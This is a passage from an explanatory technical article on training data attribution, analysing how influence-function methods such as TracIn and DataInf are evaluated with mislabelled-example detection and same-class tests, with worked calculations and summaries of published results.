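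$$\nabla_{w_k} L = (p_k - y_k)\,x = r_k\,x$$

The squared length of the whole gradient is then $\lVert r \rVert^2 \lVert x \rVert^2$, which is also the example's self-influence as measured by the gradient dot product.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the classifier gives each of two cat pictures the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. One picture is correctly labelled, so its residual is (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) and the sum of squares is 0.015. The other is labelled "dog", so its residual is (0.9, −0.95, 0.05) and the sum of squares is 1.715. If both inputs have the same length, the mislabelled picture has about 114 times the self-influence of the correctly labelled one.

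The held-out version follows from the same formula, because the dot product of two gradients is $(r \cdot r')(x \cdot x')$. If a correctly labelled test picture of a cat also gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the dot product of its residual with that of the correctly labelled training picture is +0.015, and with that of the mislabelled one it is −0.135. If the inputs are similar, so that $x \cdot x'$ is positive, the correctly labelled picture helps a little and the mislabelled one hurts nine times as much.

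But the mislabelled cat helps with some test items. For a test picture of a dog that gets 0.9 for "dog", the product is +0.1425. For a horse it is −0.0075. The three products add up to zero, so if the mislabelled cat were equally similar to cats, dogs and horses, its average effect on a balanced test set would be zero. It is harmful on average only because it looks more like other cats, which gives the −0.135 for cats more weight. The self-influence version doesn't depend on this difference in similarity.

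A training example with a large residual has a larger effect on almost every test item, whether it helps or harms. Pruthi and colleagues noticed this when they listed the most influential training examples for particular Wikipedia articles and photographs. Training examples that the model had misclassified kept appearing for unrelated test items, so the researchers removed these examples from the lists to make any pattern easier to see.

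The influence function adds the inverse Hessian to this. For logistic regression, which is the two-class case, the formula given by Koh and Liang makes the size of an example's self-influence

$$(1 - p)^2 \; x^{\top} H^{-1} x$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's own label. An email that gets 0.9 for its label has a first factor of 0.01. If its label were flipped, the factor would be 0.81. The other factor is large for unusual inputs, because few other examples resist a change in that direction. To see how much the residual matters, Koh and Liang left the training example's residual out of the formula for a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. The formula then greatly overestimated the influence of many images that should have had almost none.

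### After the network has learned the wrong label

The calculation assumes that the model's prediction still differs from the wrong label. But a large neural network often has enough parameters to memorise every label in its training set, including the wrong ones.

Suppose the network eventually gives the mislabelled cat a probability of 0.99 for "dog" and 0.005 for each of the other classes. Its squared residual then falls from 1.715 to 0.00015. A correctly labelled picture whose label gets a probability of 0.99 has the same squared residual, and one whose label gets 0.9 has a squared residual 100 times larger. A score that uses only the final gradients could therefore rank the mislabelled picture below some of the correctly labelled ones. The linear calculation still applies because the last layer of such a network is usually a softmax classifier whose input comes from the layer below.

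TracIn avoids this problem by including earlier checkpoints. Early in training, a network has often learned what cats generally look like but hasn't yet memorised the exceptions. If one checkpoint comes from that stage and another from the end, the mislabelled picture's squared residuals add up to about 1.715 and the clean picture's to about 0.015, with almost all of each sum coming from the earlier checkpoint.

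Pruthi and colleagues give the same reason for not relying on late checkpoints, where the gradients are tiny. They recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily and avoiding the very beginning, when it fluctuates. In their experiment with handwritten digits, scores from a single mid-training checkpoint matched those from the full run better than scores from the last checkpoint did.

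The best checkpoint may also depend on the class. When the researchers ranked photographs using one checkpoint at a time, the checkpoint from the 30th pass through the data put more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while the one from the 150th put more mislabelled trucks there. They think this is because the network learns different classes at different times.

### Spam, photographs and sentence pairs

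Koh and Liang ran the self-influence version on Enron1, a set of real emails labelled as spam or not. They flipped a random 10% of the labels on 4,147 emails and trained a logistic regression on the emails' word counts. They then simulated a person who checks emails in the order of the ranking and corrects any flipped labels, and repeated the experiment 40 times with different labels flipped. Checking in order of self-influence found the flipped labels faster than checking at random or starting with the emails that had the highest training loss. Accuracy on 1,035 test emails also recovered faster. This is a favourable case for the influence function, because logistic regression has the kind of loss the formula assumes.

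The photographs that Pruthi and colleagues used are harder, because the network can memorise them. They trained a deep network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 after changing 5,000 labels to plausible wrong ones. The wrong labels lowered its accuracy on test images from 93.4% to 87.0%. The network matched 99.6% of the 50,000 training labels, including the changed ones, so it disagreed with only about 200 and must have learned at least 4,800 of the 5,000 wrong labels.

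TracIn used nine checkpoints from this run, one every 30 passes through the data. The first 20% of its ranking (10,000 images) contained more than 80% of the wrong labels (at least 4,000). The influence function found less than half of the wrong labels in the first 20% of its ranking, as did representer points, a method that breaks a prediction down into contributions from the training examples. Correcting the labels that TracIn found also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other two methods.

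All three methods used only the network's last layer, to limit computation. The comparison is still unequal, because the influence function and representer points used only the end of training, when the network had learned almost all the wrong labels. TracIn's large lead may therefore come mostly from the early checkpoints, rather than from a better formula at any given checkpoint. TracIn also weights checkpoints by learning rate, which fell a thousandfold during training, so late checkpoints count less. This weighting doesn't explain the lead, because the results were similar when every checkpoint had equal weight.

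TracIn also did best on handwritten digits, where the network was small enough for TracIn and the influence function to use every layer. Adding up the effects of every training step found the wrong labels only slightly faster than using checkpoints. The network's accuracy on its training set, including the wrong labels, was 89.94%, close to what it would be if it had learned all the clean labels and none of the wrong ones. It hadn't memorised every label, but the accuracy doesn't show which ones it missed.

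Kwon and colleagues ran the held-out version on language tasks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, with LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model. The four tasks, from the GLUE collection of language tests, were recognising paraphrases, judging whether a film review is positive, matching questions that mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each task has two classes, and the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels at random. They ran each experiment 20 times and ranked the training examples by their effect on the loss on separate validation data.

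The purpose was to see how much a faster approximation would lose. The influence function needs the inverse of an average of $n$ matrices, one for each training example. DataInf instead takes the average of the $n$ inverses, each of which has a simple formula:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g_i g_i^{\top} + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

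The two sides can be quite different. In a model with one parameter, two examples with squared gradients of 1 and 9 and a damping of 1 give 1/6, or about 0.17, on the left and 0.3 on the right. Here the difference multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged, but with more parameters it can change the ranking.

DataInf had a significantly higher AUC than the gradient dot product on all four tasks. It also did better than LiSSA, an older method that approximates the inverse through repeated small corrections and often failed to converge. Its AUC was about as high as that of the full damped formula, and sometimes higher. For 4,500 question pairs, DataInf took 13 seconds, LiSSA 70 seconds and the full formula 11,279 seconds (just over three hours). Results were similar when LoRA used smaller or larger matrices, although with the largest ones the full formula exceeded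 the 12-hour limit on every task.

All of these methods use only the final model, so memorised labels could cause the same problem here as they do with photographs. The problem may be smaller because LoRA trains relatively few parameters, which gives it less capacity to memorise exceptions.

### Results from 2025

The f-INE method, which Panda and colleagues designed to account for training noise, did about as well as TracIn on this test. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels changed at random, and ranked the images by self-influence. On average, the share of wrong labels that f-INE found was 0.05% higher than TracIn's, 3.83% higher than the influence function's and 13.85% higher than TRAK's. TRAK is a 2023 method that compresses the gradients into a shorter list of numbers and then makes a correction similar to the influence function's.

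On CIFAR-10, f-INE again performed about as well as TracIn, in a deeper network and averaged over three training runs. It beat TRAK by 10.21% and the influence function by 14.04%, and its results varied slightly less between runs. TRAK and the influence function ranked in the opposite order on the digits, so a ranking of methods from one dataset may not hold for another. f-INE and TracIn both collect gradients throughout training, which fits the explanation that early checkpoints help most.

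Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, tried to improve existing scores by giving more weight to some layers of the network than others. They found that gradients from different layers differ greatly in how well they identify influential examples. Their method multiplies the test item's gradient in each layer by a weight before computing the score:

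$$\tilde\tau(z', z) = g_{z'}^{\top}\, \mathrm{Diag}(w)\, K\, g_z$$

Here $w$ denotes the weights, and $K$ is the matrix that the original method places between the two gradients. TracIn uses no such matrix, so $K$ is the identity matrix.

Nobody knows the true influences, so the procedure learns the weights from the examples that the existing method ranks highest. On the assumption that most of these really are influential, it adjusts the weights to make their scores stand out from the rest. Learning the weights usually takes less than a minute. The researchers acknowledge that the weights inherit some of the existing method's biases.

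They tested the weights on 50,000 images from ImageNet with 10% of the labels corrupted, ranking the images by a normalised form of self-influence. They used two networks, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives the AUC for finding the wrong labels and the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well the influence scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data.

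| Network | Method | AUC | AUC with weights | LDS | LDS with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TracIn | 0.544 | 0.615 | 0.114 | 0.239 |
| ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.597 | 0.677 | 0.169 | 0.233 |
| ViT-B/16 | TracIn | 0.713 | 0.836 | 0.097 | 0.176 |
| ViT-B/16 | TRAK | 0.801 | 0.835 | 0.148 | 0.167 |

The weights improved every result, but results without them were low, and unweighted TracIn on ResNet-18 was barely better than chance. TRAK did better than TracIn on both networks, whereas Panda and colleagues found the opposite on smaller images. These findings may not conflict, because "TracIn" can refer to different scores. Li, Le and colleagues use a common simplification, the gradient dot product at a single set of parameters, which leaves out the early checkpoints that probably helped TracIn so much on CIFAR-10.

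The network on which the methods work better also depends on the measure. With or without weights, both methods had a higher AUC on ViT-B/16 but a higher LDS on ResNet-18. This may be because the two networks had memorised the wrong labels to different degrees, which would change the AUC even if the methods estimated influence equally well on both. The measures also differ in that the AUC here depends on each image's influence on itself, and the LDS on its influence on other images.

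## What a good score on the mislabelled-example test leaves open

Researchers often use the mislabelled-example test as a general check on influence estimates, reasoning that a method that finds flipped labels probably estimates influence well too. Wang and colleagues compared their data value embedding with retraining where they could, and used this test where leave-one-out retraining would take too much computation. They stress that they did not design the embedding to find wrong labels. Passing the test doesn't guarantee good influence estimates, though, because some scores find flipped labels without estimating influence at all. A perfect measure of influence could also miss some flipped labels.

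### Training loss finds many of the same labels

The simplest way to look for wrong labels is to sort the training examples by their loss. This takes one pass through the data and needs no gradients, Hessian or test items. If the spam filter gives an invoice mislabelled "spam" a low probability of being spam, its loss is high and it moves to the top of the list.

Koh and Liang included training loss as a baseline in their spam experiment, where self-influence found the flipped labels faster. Brophy and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they compared eight influence methods on boosted decision trees. They used 22 datasets and four popular software packages, and changed 40% of the training labels. They then ranked the examples by how much each raised the loss on held-out data, and checked between 5% and 30% of them. The best methods were BoostIn, which adapts TracIn to trees,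 and LeafInfSP, a fast simplification of the influence function. Both ranked slightly above training loss, but on average all three found about the same number of wrong labels.

Loss and self-influence rise together because both depend on $p$, the probability that the model gives to an example's own label. In logistic regression, the loss is $-\log p$, and self-influence is $(1-p)^2$ times a factor that is larger for unusual inputs. When $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30 and $(1-p)^2$ rises from 0.01 to 0.81. If the other factor were the same for every email, loss and self-influence would rank the emails identically and have the same AUC.

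The same is roughly true with more than two classes. The squared length of the residual is then $(1-p)^2$ plus the squares of the probabilities the model gives to the other classes. Those probabilities add up to $1-p$, so the total is between $(1-p)^2$ and $2(1-p)^2$.

Self-influence and loss rank examples differently only when some inputs are more unusual than others. Suppose the model gives an ordinary email's label a probability of $p = 0.2$ and an oddly worded email's label $p = 0.4$, and their factors for unusualness are 1 and 3. The ordinary email has the higher loss (1.61 against 0.92), but the odd one has the higher self-influence (1.08 against 0.64). This can help find wrong labels, because training on an unusual email pulls the model towards that email's label and so lowers its loss. That may be why self-influence did better than loss on the spam data.

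A good AUC therefore means little unless the researchers also report the AUC for training loss. Kwon and colleagues compared DataInf only with other influence scores, so their results don't show how well sorting the sentence pairs by loss would have worked.

The test can even succeed on examples that had no influence on the model. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) trained a model to translate German into English on about 6 million clean sentence pairs. After training, they drew 4,096 of the pairs and shuffled the English sentences of 256 of them, so that the translations no longer matched. Their version of self-influence separated the shuffled pairs from the others with an AUC of up to 0.938, even though the model had not trained on the shuffled pairs.

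The model had never trained on the shuffled pairs. The scores might still estimate the effect of adding those pairs to the training data, but nobody checked that effect. A simpler explanation is that the scores picked out pairs that fitted badly with what the model had already learned, which is roughly what training loss measures.

### An approximation that beats the exact score

DataInf found flipped labels about as well as the full damped formula, and sometimes better, even though its estimates don't follow the formula's very closely. The correlation of 0.64 between the two came from a model with the smallest LoRA matrices that Kwon and colleagues tried, and the agreement generally fell as the matrices grew. Their main detection results come from larger matrices.

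Kwon and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that the influence function was not designed to find wrong labels, and a correctly labelled example can also have a large influence if it is ambiguous and near the boundary between classes. The other is that the damping constant may have made the full formula worse. They leave a proper analysis to future work.

The full formula doesn't always get the highest AUC, so a method's AUC must depend partly on something other than how closely the method follows that formula. DataInf's estimates might be closer than the full formula's to the results of retraining, but Kwon and colleagues did no retraining that could show this.

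Schioppa and colleagues found the same thing on handwritten digits, using a network with only about 3,000 parameters so that they could compute the Hessian exactly. Their method, named Arnoldi after its algorithm, keeps only the directions in which the Hessian is largest. With enough directions, it found wrong labels better than the exact Hessian did. They suggest this is because the exact Hessian is close to zero in some directions, which causes trouble when one inverts it.

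If a gradient has a component of 2 in a direction with curvature 4, that direction adds $2^2/4 = 1$ to the self-influence. A component of only 0.1 in an almost flat direction with curvature 0.001 adds $0.1^2/0.001 = 10$. The flat direction contributes ten times as much, even though the gradient's component along it is much smaller. Arnoldi leaves such directions out, and damping reduces their effect, so a different damping constant might have changed the result for DataInf as well.

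Even exact retraining can do worse on the test than an estimate. One example uses the four points on a line from earlier, with the last one moved from (4, 8) to (5, 10). The point (1, −1) is still the only mislabelled one. The table gives the size of each point's self-influence and its training loss.

| Training point | Exact retraining | Influence function | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), mislabelled | 0.46 | 0.44 | 8.54 |
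| (2, 4) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| (3, 6) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| (5, 10) | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Exact retraining gives the clean point (5, 10) more than twice the self-influence of the mislabelled one. The mislabelled point ranks above the other two clean points, so the AUC is 0.67. The influence function underestimates the self-influence of (5, 10) so badly that the mislabelled point ranks first and the AUC is 1. Ranking by training loss also gives an AUC of 1. The influence function's underestimate mostly disappears in large datasets, but it can still occur for an example with few close neighbours.

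The AUC also doesn't measure most of the ranking. If 100 of 1,000 emails are mislabelled, a method could get the order right or wrong for 499,500 pairs of emails. The AUC depends only on the 90,000 pairs (18%) that contain one mislabelled email and one clean one. A method could reverse the true order of all 900 clean emails and keep the same AUC.

This may be one reason why very different methods often score alike. *Integrated Influence* (2025), a paper on an attribution method of that name, compared several methods on 1,000 digits and 1,000 photographs with 10% of the labels flipped, and all of them reached similar AUCs. On a larger digit network with 800,000 parameters, Schioppa and colleagues found an AUC of 0.982 for Arnoldi and 0.986 for a compressed gradient dot product, which leaves out the Hessian. The two methods also scored nearly the same on a large vision transformer, and the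 researchers suggest that curvature may not matter for this test. Curvature can still greatly affect the influence scores themselves, as the clothing experiment by Li and colleagues showed.

Choices that have nothing to do with accuracy can also change the result. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues found that detection on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels depended on which change to the training their scores described. A score may therefore get a low AUC even if it accurately estimates the effect of the change it describes. Li, Le and colleagues, who learned weights for each layer, divided every self-influence score by the sum of the top-ranked scores. They used the top 10 for one network and the top 100 for the other because those numbers worked best on this test. A company couldn't choose the number this way with real data, because it wouldn't know which of its labels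 were wrong.

### Correct labels with high self-influence

Suppose the company's training data contain a single invoice in Icelandic, correctly labelled as legitimate. Without it, the filter would probably block Icelandic invoices, so the invoice's true self-influence is high. A method that ranks this invoice above some of the examples with flipped labels may be right about influence, but that ranking lowers its AUC.

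Ambiguous examples cause the same problem. Koh and Liang trained a classifier on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, one of which showed both animals. The classifier gave that photograph's label a probability of 77%, and every other photograph's label at least 90%. For that photograph, the factor $(1-p)^2$ is therefore about five times the next highest value, although the label isn't wrong.

Schioppa and colleagues examined how their method ranked ImageNet photographs with the original labels. The top tenth contained mislabelled photographs, but also ambiguous ones with cluttered backgrounds and several objects. In the middle, many photographs showed more than one instance of the labelled object or had a busy background. In the bottom tenth, the object usually filled most of the picture.

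They did the same with ParaCrawl, 100 million German-English sentence pairs gathered automatically from the web. One pair in the top 10% by self-influence was two unrelated English phrases, "View Public Profile" and "The time now is 01:18 pm." The lowest 1% was clean but mostly very short pairs, such as "Statistik Schweiz" and "Statistics Switzerland". An example can therefore have low self-influence without being useful, or high self-influence without being wrong.

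Some examples with high self-influence make a model better. In 2020, Feldman and Zhang trained many networks on random subsets of the data and, for each example, compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't. The difference estimates the example's true self-influence, averaged over many runs, and they treated a high value as a sign of memorisation. Schioppa and colleagues report that removing the memorised examples lowered test accuracy. A rare example may be the only one from which a network can learn about similar test items, as the Icelandic invoice is for the filter.

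Schioppa and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their own scores. They ranked ImageNet images by self-influence, removed an equal share from either the top or the bottom of the ranking, and retrained the network each time. Removing the images with low self-influence did more damage. So the images with high self-influence helped the network less on average, probably because they were a mixture of mistakes, confusing pictures and rare but useful ones.

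The held-out version of the test can distinguish some of these, but only if the held-out data include other Icelandic invoices. Training on the Icelandic invoice lowers the loss on those.

### Effects on other items

The company wants to know which training emails caused the filter to block a particular invoice, but self-influence scores can't show this. With 1,000 training emails and 200 test emails, the self-influence version of the test uses the 1,000 self-influence scores and checks none of the 200,000 scores for pairs of a training email and a test email.

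A method can get every self-influence score right and still miscalculate the influence of training examples on test examples. Suppose a program computes the gradient dot product but orders the parameters differently in training and test gradients. If a training email and a test email both have the gradient (3, 0), the dot product should be 9, but the program reads the test gradient as (0, 3) and returns 0. The training email's self-influence is still 9 because the program uses the training gradient twice, so the fault doesn't affect the result of the mislabelled-example test.

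The held-out version would probably expose this fault, since it compares training examples with other items. But it uses only the average over those items. If a training email raises the loss on one invoice by 0.3 and lowers it on another by 0.1, the average effect is a rise of 0.1. A method that estimates a rise of 0.1 for both invoices gets the average right but is wrong about each invoice, and has the wrong sign for the second.

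Brophy and colleagues' results suggest that this matters in practice. LeafInfSP was one of the two best methods for finding wrong labels, but it did much worse when the researchers used its scores to choose which training labels to change in order to alter a single prediction.

### Random flips and real mistakes

When an experimenter flips labels at random, each mislabelled example is usually surrounded by similar examples with correct labels, which makes it easy to find. People and software often repeat the same mistake, so similar examples can share the same wrong label, which can make the errors harder to find.

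Suppose the company receives 100 invoices from one supplier, and an employee labels 95 of them as spam by mistake. The filter learns to give every email from this supplier a 95% probability of being spam. For the 95 mislabelled invoices, $(1-p)^2$ is 0.0025. For the five correctly labelled ones it is 0.9025, or 361 times larger. Someone who checks the emails in order of self-influence or loss would start with the five correct labels. The scores may still be quite accurate, because removing one of 95 similar mistakes changes very little.

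The held-out version can still find the mistakes if the held-out data include correctly labelled invoices from this supplier, because each mislabelled training invoice raises the loss on them. Li and colleagues specify a trusted set with verified labels for this reason. If the same employee labelled the held-out emails, the mislabelled invoices would look helpful.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, studied errors that affect one class much more than another. They first trained a small network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, after relabelling a random 20% of the 9s as 4s. They then averaged each training image's influence over all the test images the network got wrong. Almost 90% of the relabelled images scored above a threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.4% of the others. For one misclassified 9 they examined closely, the ten most harmful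 training images had all been relabelled, and the ten most helpful were all correctly labelled 9s.

The results were much weaker on chest X-rays. The researchers trained a larger network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, after flipping 20% of the positive labels to negative. The flipped scans still tended to have more harmful scores, but many other scans also had harmful scores. For one misclassified scan, only three of the ten most harmful training scans had flipped labels. Some of the harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts.

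Jørgensen and colleagues consider three flipped labels in a list of ten scans meaningful because only 20% of the training labels were wrong. But at that rate, ten scans chosen at random would include at least three with flipped labels about 32% of the time. The actual rate was lower, because the researchers flipped the labels of 20% of the positive scans and none of the negative ones. If half the scans were positive, 10% of all the labels were flipped, and the chance falls to about 7%. Either way, one list of ten is weak evidence. The other seven scans count as correctly labelled only because the researchers hadn't changed their labels, so some of those labels could also be wrong.

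It isn't clear why the method did worse on X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the network may not have learned the complex structures in the scans, or that computing the Hessian for only the last layer left out too much. Schioppa and colleagues got mixed results from using fewer layers. In their translation model, using only the last three layers of the part that produces the English sentence lowered the AUC from 0.938 to 0.837, but in their vision transformer, using only the top 10% of the parameters made almost no difference.

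Both experiments flipped labels at random within one class, so the kind of label error can't explain the difference. The X-ray result shows that a method can do very well on simple digits and much less well on harder images with the same kind of error. Because the errors were random, it doesn't show how well influence functions work on mistakes that doctors actually make.

ParaCrawl contains real errors, including pairs in the wrong languages and translations that cover only part of the original. Schioppa and colleagues scored its pairs with a model trained on cleaner data, then trained new models on the pairs with the lowest self-influence. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which compares a model's output with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on all of ParaCrawl gave a score of 17.8, and simple filtering rules raised it to 22.6. Training on the 10% with the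 lowest self-influence gave 30.8. The lowest 1%, which were mostly very short pairs, gave only 19.6.

Self-influence can therefore find real errors as well as artificial ones, at least when many are as obvious as those in ParaCrawl. But the model that produced the scores had never been trained on ParaCrawl, so this success doesn't show that the scores measure what a model learned from each sentence pair.

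### What the test can still show

Someone cleaning a dataset wants to find wrong labels, and the test measures that directly, so the scores don't need to measure influence. Schioppa and colleagues added their self-influence filter to the data-cleaning system that had won a 2018 competition, and the BLEU score rose from 36.3 to 37.4. Brophy and colleagues describe a similar use in medicine, where researchers gave less weight to training images with unusual influence scores and got more accurate models.

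Failing the test can also reveal a real fault in an influence method. In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024), someone using the influence function's ranking would have to check 75% of a small set of CIFAR-10 photographs to find 80% of the wrong labels. Someone checking at random would have to check 80% of the set. With the ranking from the study's own method, Forward-INF, more than 80% of the wrong labels were in the first 300 photographs. The study attributes the influence function's failure to the gradients of mislabelled photographs, which can be smaller than those of correctly labelled ones.

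Small gradients would be expected if the network had memorised the wrong labels. Retraining the network without a memorised photograph would probably change its prediction for that photograph a great deal, so the photograph's true self-influence would be large. A score close to zero would then be a wrong estimate of influence as well as unhelpful for cleaning data.

The same method can pass or fail depending on how long the model has trained. Schioppa and colleagues trained their larger digit network for 10 passes through the data and, in a separate run, for 100. TracIn's AUC fell from 0.987 in the shorter run to 0.631 in the longer one when it used only the last checkpoint, and from 0.997 to 0.923 when it used ten checkpoints. When they added a penalty on large parameters to the longer run, which reduces memorisation, the AUC with one checkpoint was 0.993. A researcher who tested only one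 of these networks could conclude that TracIn with a single checkpoint works almost perfectly or that it barely works, depending on the network.

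## The same-class test and the objections to it

The same-class test uses the scores for one test item at a time, unlike the mislabelled-example test. If the spam filter blocks an email, one would expect the training emails that contributed most to that decision to be spam too. The dataset already gives the class of every training example, so a researcher can check this without retraining the model or corrupting any labels.

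### One ranking and three measures

Hanawa and colleagues designed their version for explanations that justify a prediction by showing a similar training example, such as "this is a cat because that similar picture was a cat". Their identical class test takes the training example with the highest score $R$, where higher means more relevant, and checks whether its class $\bar y$ is the class $\hat y_{\text{test}}$ that the model predicted for the test item:

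$$\arg\max_{z} R(z_{\text{test}}, z) = (\bar x, \bar y) \;\Longrightarrow\; \bar y = \hat y_{\text{test}}$$

A method's success rate is the share of test items that pass. A stricter version of the test requires all ten of the highest-scoring examples to belong to the predicted class.

Using the predicted class rather than the true class matters when the model is wrong. If the filter blocks an invoice, the predicted class is "spam", so an estimate passes the test if the top-ranked training email is labelled "spam". Someone investigating the error would also look for that kind of email.

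Kwon and colleagues instead use the test item's own class and look further down the ranking. Their class-detection AUC is the probability that a random training example of the test item's class ranks as more helpful than a random example of another class. Their second measure, recall, is the share of same-class examples among the $s$ most helpful, where $s$ is the number of training examples in each class. They average both measures over the test items.

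Suppose the test item is an invoice and the training data contain three invoices and three newsletters. The scores follow Kwon and colleagues' sign convention, so a negative score means the example helped.

| Rank | Class | Influence score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoice | −5 |
| 2 | newsletter | −3 |
| 3 | invoice | −2 |
| 4 | invoice | −1 |
| 5 | newsletter | +1 |
| 6 | newsletter | +4 |

The three invoices and three newsletters form nine invoice-newsletter pairs. The first invoice ranks above all three newsletters and the other two invoices rank above two each, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Two of the top three emails are invoices, so the recall is 2/3. If the model classified the test email correctly, the email also passes the identical class test. If the top two emails swapped places, the AUC would fall to 0.67, the recall would stay the same and the test email would fail the identical class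 test.

All three measures depend only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to every score in the table would make all six emails count as harmful without changing any of the results. Kwon and colleagues expect same-class examples to have negative scores, but their measures don't test this.

Hanawa and colleagues also propose a harder version, the identical subclass test. They randomly divide a dataset's classes into two groups, A and B, and train the model only to tell A from B. If cats and frogs are both in group A, for example, a test picture of a cat passes only if the highest-scoring training picture is also a cat. The test uses only items that the model put in the right group. The random division keeps the result from depending on any natural grouping, such as animals and vehicles.

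### Fourteen scores on six datasets

Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 scores on two sets of images (MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs), two sets of text (questions and news articles) and two tables of measurements. They trained a logistic regression and at least one neural network on each dataset. For each combination of dataset and model, they ran the experiment ten times, each time training on a subset of the data and drawing 500 test items.

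The table gives average success rates for six of the scores. Two of them compare the examples without using gradients. One compares the raw inputs, such as pixels, and the other compares the values in the last hidden layer, which a network computes just before its output.

| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
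| Influence function, cosine version | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |

The gradient cosine did best on both tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it for this kind of explanation. The influence function did worse than comparing the raw inputs, which ignores the model. With small neural networks, the influence function's success rate on the identical class test was 0.09 for the digits and 0.10 for the photographs. Both datasets have ten classes, so picking a training image at random would do about as well.

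The news articles include examples of these failures. For a headline about John Kerry's growing lead in a California poll, the gradient cosine picked a headline about another poll, in which George W. Bush was slightly ahead of Kerry. The influence function picked a sports story about the death of a Greek judo athlete.

### DataInf on maths problems and pictures

Kwon and colleagues tried their version on two generative models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on three sets of text, one of sentence transformations, one of maths word problems with reasoning and one of maths word problems without it. Each set had ten classes, with 90 training and 10 test examples per class. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from written descriptions, on two tasks. One had three styles (cartoons, pixel art and line sketches) with 200 training pictures per style, and the other had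 31 subjects with three training pictures per subject.

The last column of the table shows the average recall of a random ranking, which is one divided by the number of classes.

| Task | AUC, gradient dot product | AUC, DataInf | Recall, gradient dot product | Recall, DataInf | Recall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.10 |
| Maths, no reasoning | 0.770 | 1.000 | 0.258 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
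| Maths, with reasoning | 0.772 | 1.000 | 0.258 | 0.996 | 0.10 |
| Picture style | 0.692 | 0.820 | 0.533 | 0.687 | 0.33 |
| Picture subject | 0.820 | 0.865 | 0.210 | 0.315 | 0.03 |

DataInf did better on every task. The difference was largest on the maths problems, where its ranking was almost perfect and the gradient dot product's recall was only 0.258. That recall varied greatly between test problems (standard deviation 0.388). LiSSA, the older approximation, gave invalid scores in some runs, and rescaling the gradients only made its results the same as the dot product's.

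The test on picture subjects shows how an AUC can make a ranking look better than its top results are. Only three of the 93 training pictures show the right subject. With an AUC of 0.865, an average of 12 of the other 90 pictures rank above each picture of the right subject. A user who looked at DataInf's top three would typically see one picture of the right subject and two of other subjects.

An approximate inverse Hessian helped here, although the influence function did worse than the dot product in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. It may have helped because the maths problems have a lot in common. Suppose each gradient has two components, one shared by all maths problems and one specific to a class. The test problem's gradient is (3, 1), a training problem of the same class has (2, 1), and one of another class has (4, 0). Their dot products with the test gradient are 7 and 12, so the problem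 from the other class ranks first. DataInf's formula shrinks components that many training gradients share. With these two training problems and very little damping, it gives them scores in the ratio 5 to 4, so the same-class problem ranks first. Measuring how much the real gradients overlap would test this explanation.

### The label inside the gradient

The gradient cosine's near-perfect score on the identical class test has a simpler explanation. In a linear softmax classifier, the gradient is the residual times the input, so the gradient cosine splits into two factors, as Hanawa and colleagues show:

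$$\cos(g_z, g_{z'}) = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x')$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are the residuals of the two examples, and $x$ and $x'$ are their inputs. A residual is negative or zero for the labelled class and positive or zero for the others. If two examples have the same label, their residuals have matching signs, so the first factor is never negative, though it can be when the labels differ.

One can go further with a short calculation. Let $a$ be 1 minus the probability of the labelled class. The residual is then $-a$ for that class, and its other entries add up to $a$, so its length is at most $\sqrt{2}\,a$. For two examples of the same class, the labelled entries contribute $aa'$ to the dot product and no other product is negative. Therefore

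$$\cos(r, r') \;\ge\; \frac{a a'}{\sqrt{2}\,a \cdot \sqrt{2}\,a'} = \frac{1}{2}$$

When two examples have different labels, only the classes that are neither example's label can contribute positively to the dot product of their residuals. The entries for those classes make up at most half of each residual's squared length, so the cosine is at most 1/2.

The residual cosine therefore ranks every same-class example at least as high as every example of another class, regardless of what the model has learned. Suppose a classifier gives two pictures of cats a probability of 0.5 for "cat", but gives most of the rest to "horse" for one (0.45) and to "dog" for the other. Their residual cosine is 0.65. A picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, each of which the classifier half mistakes for a horse, have a residual cosine of only 0.34.

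The input cosine can still change the order. If the two cats look very different, with an input cosine of 0.2, their gradient cosine is 0.13, whereas if the cat and the dog look alike, with an input cosine of 0.9, their gradient cosine is 0.30. But a training set of thousands of examples usually contains some that are similar to the test item and have the same label, and one of these is likely to rank first.

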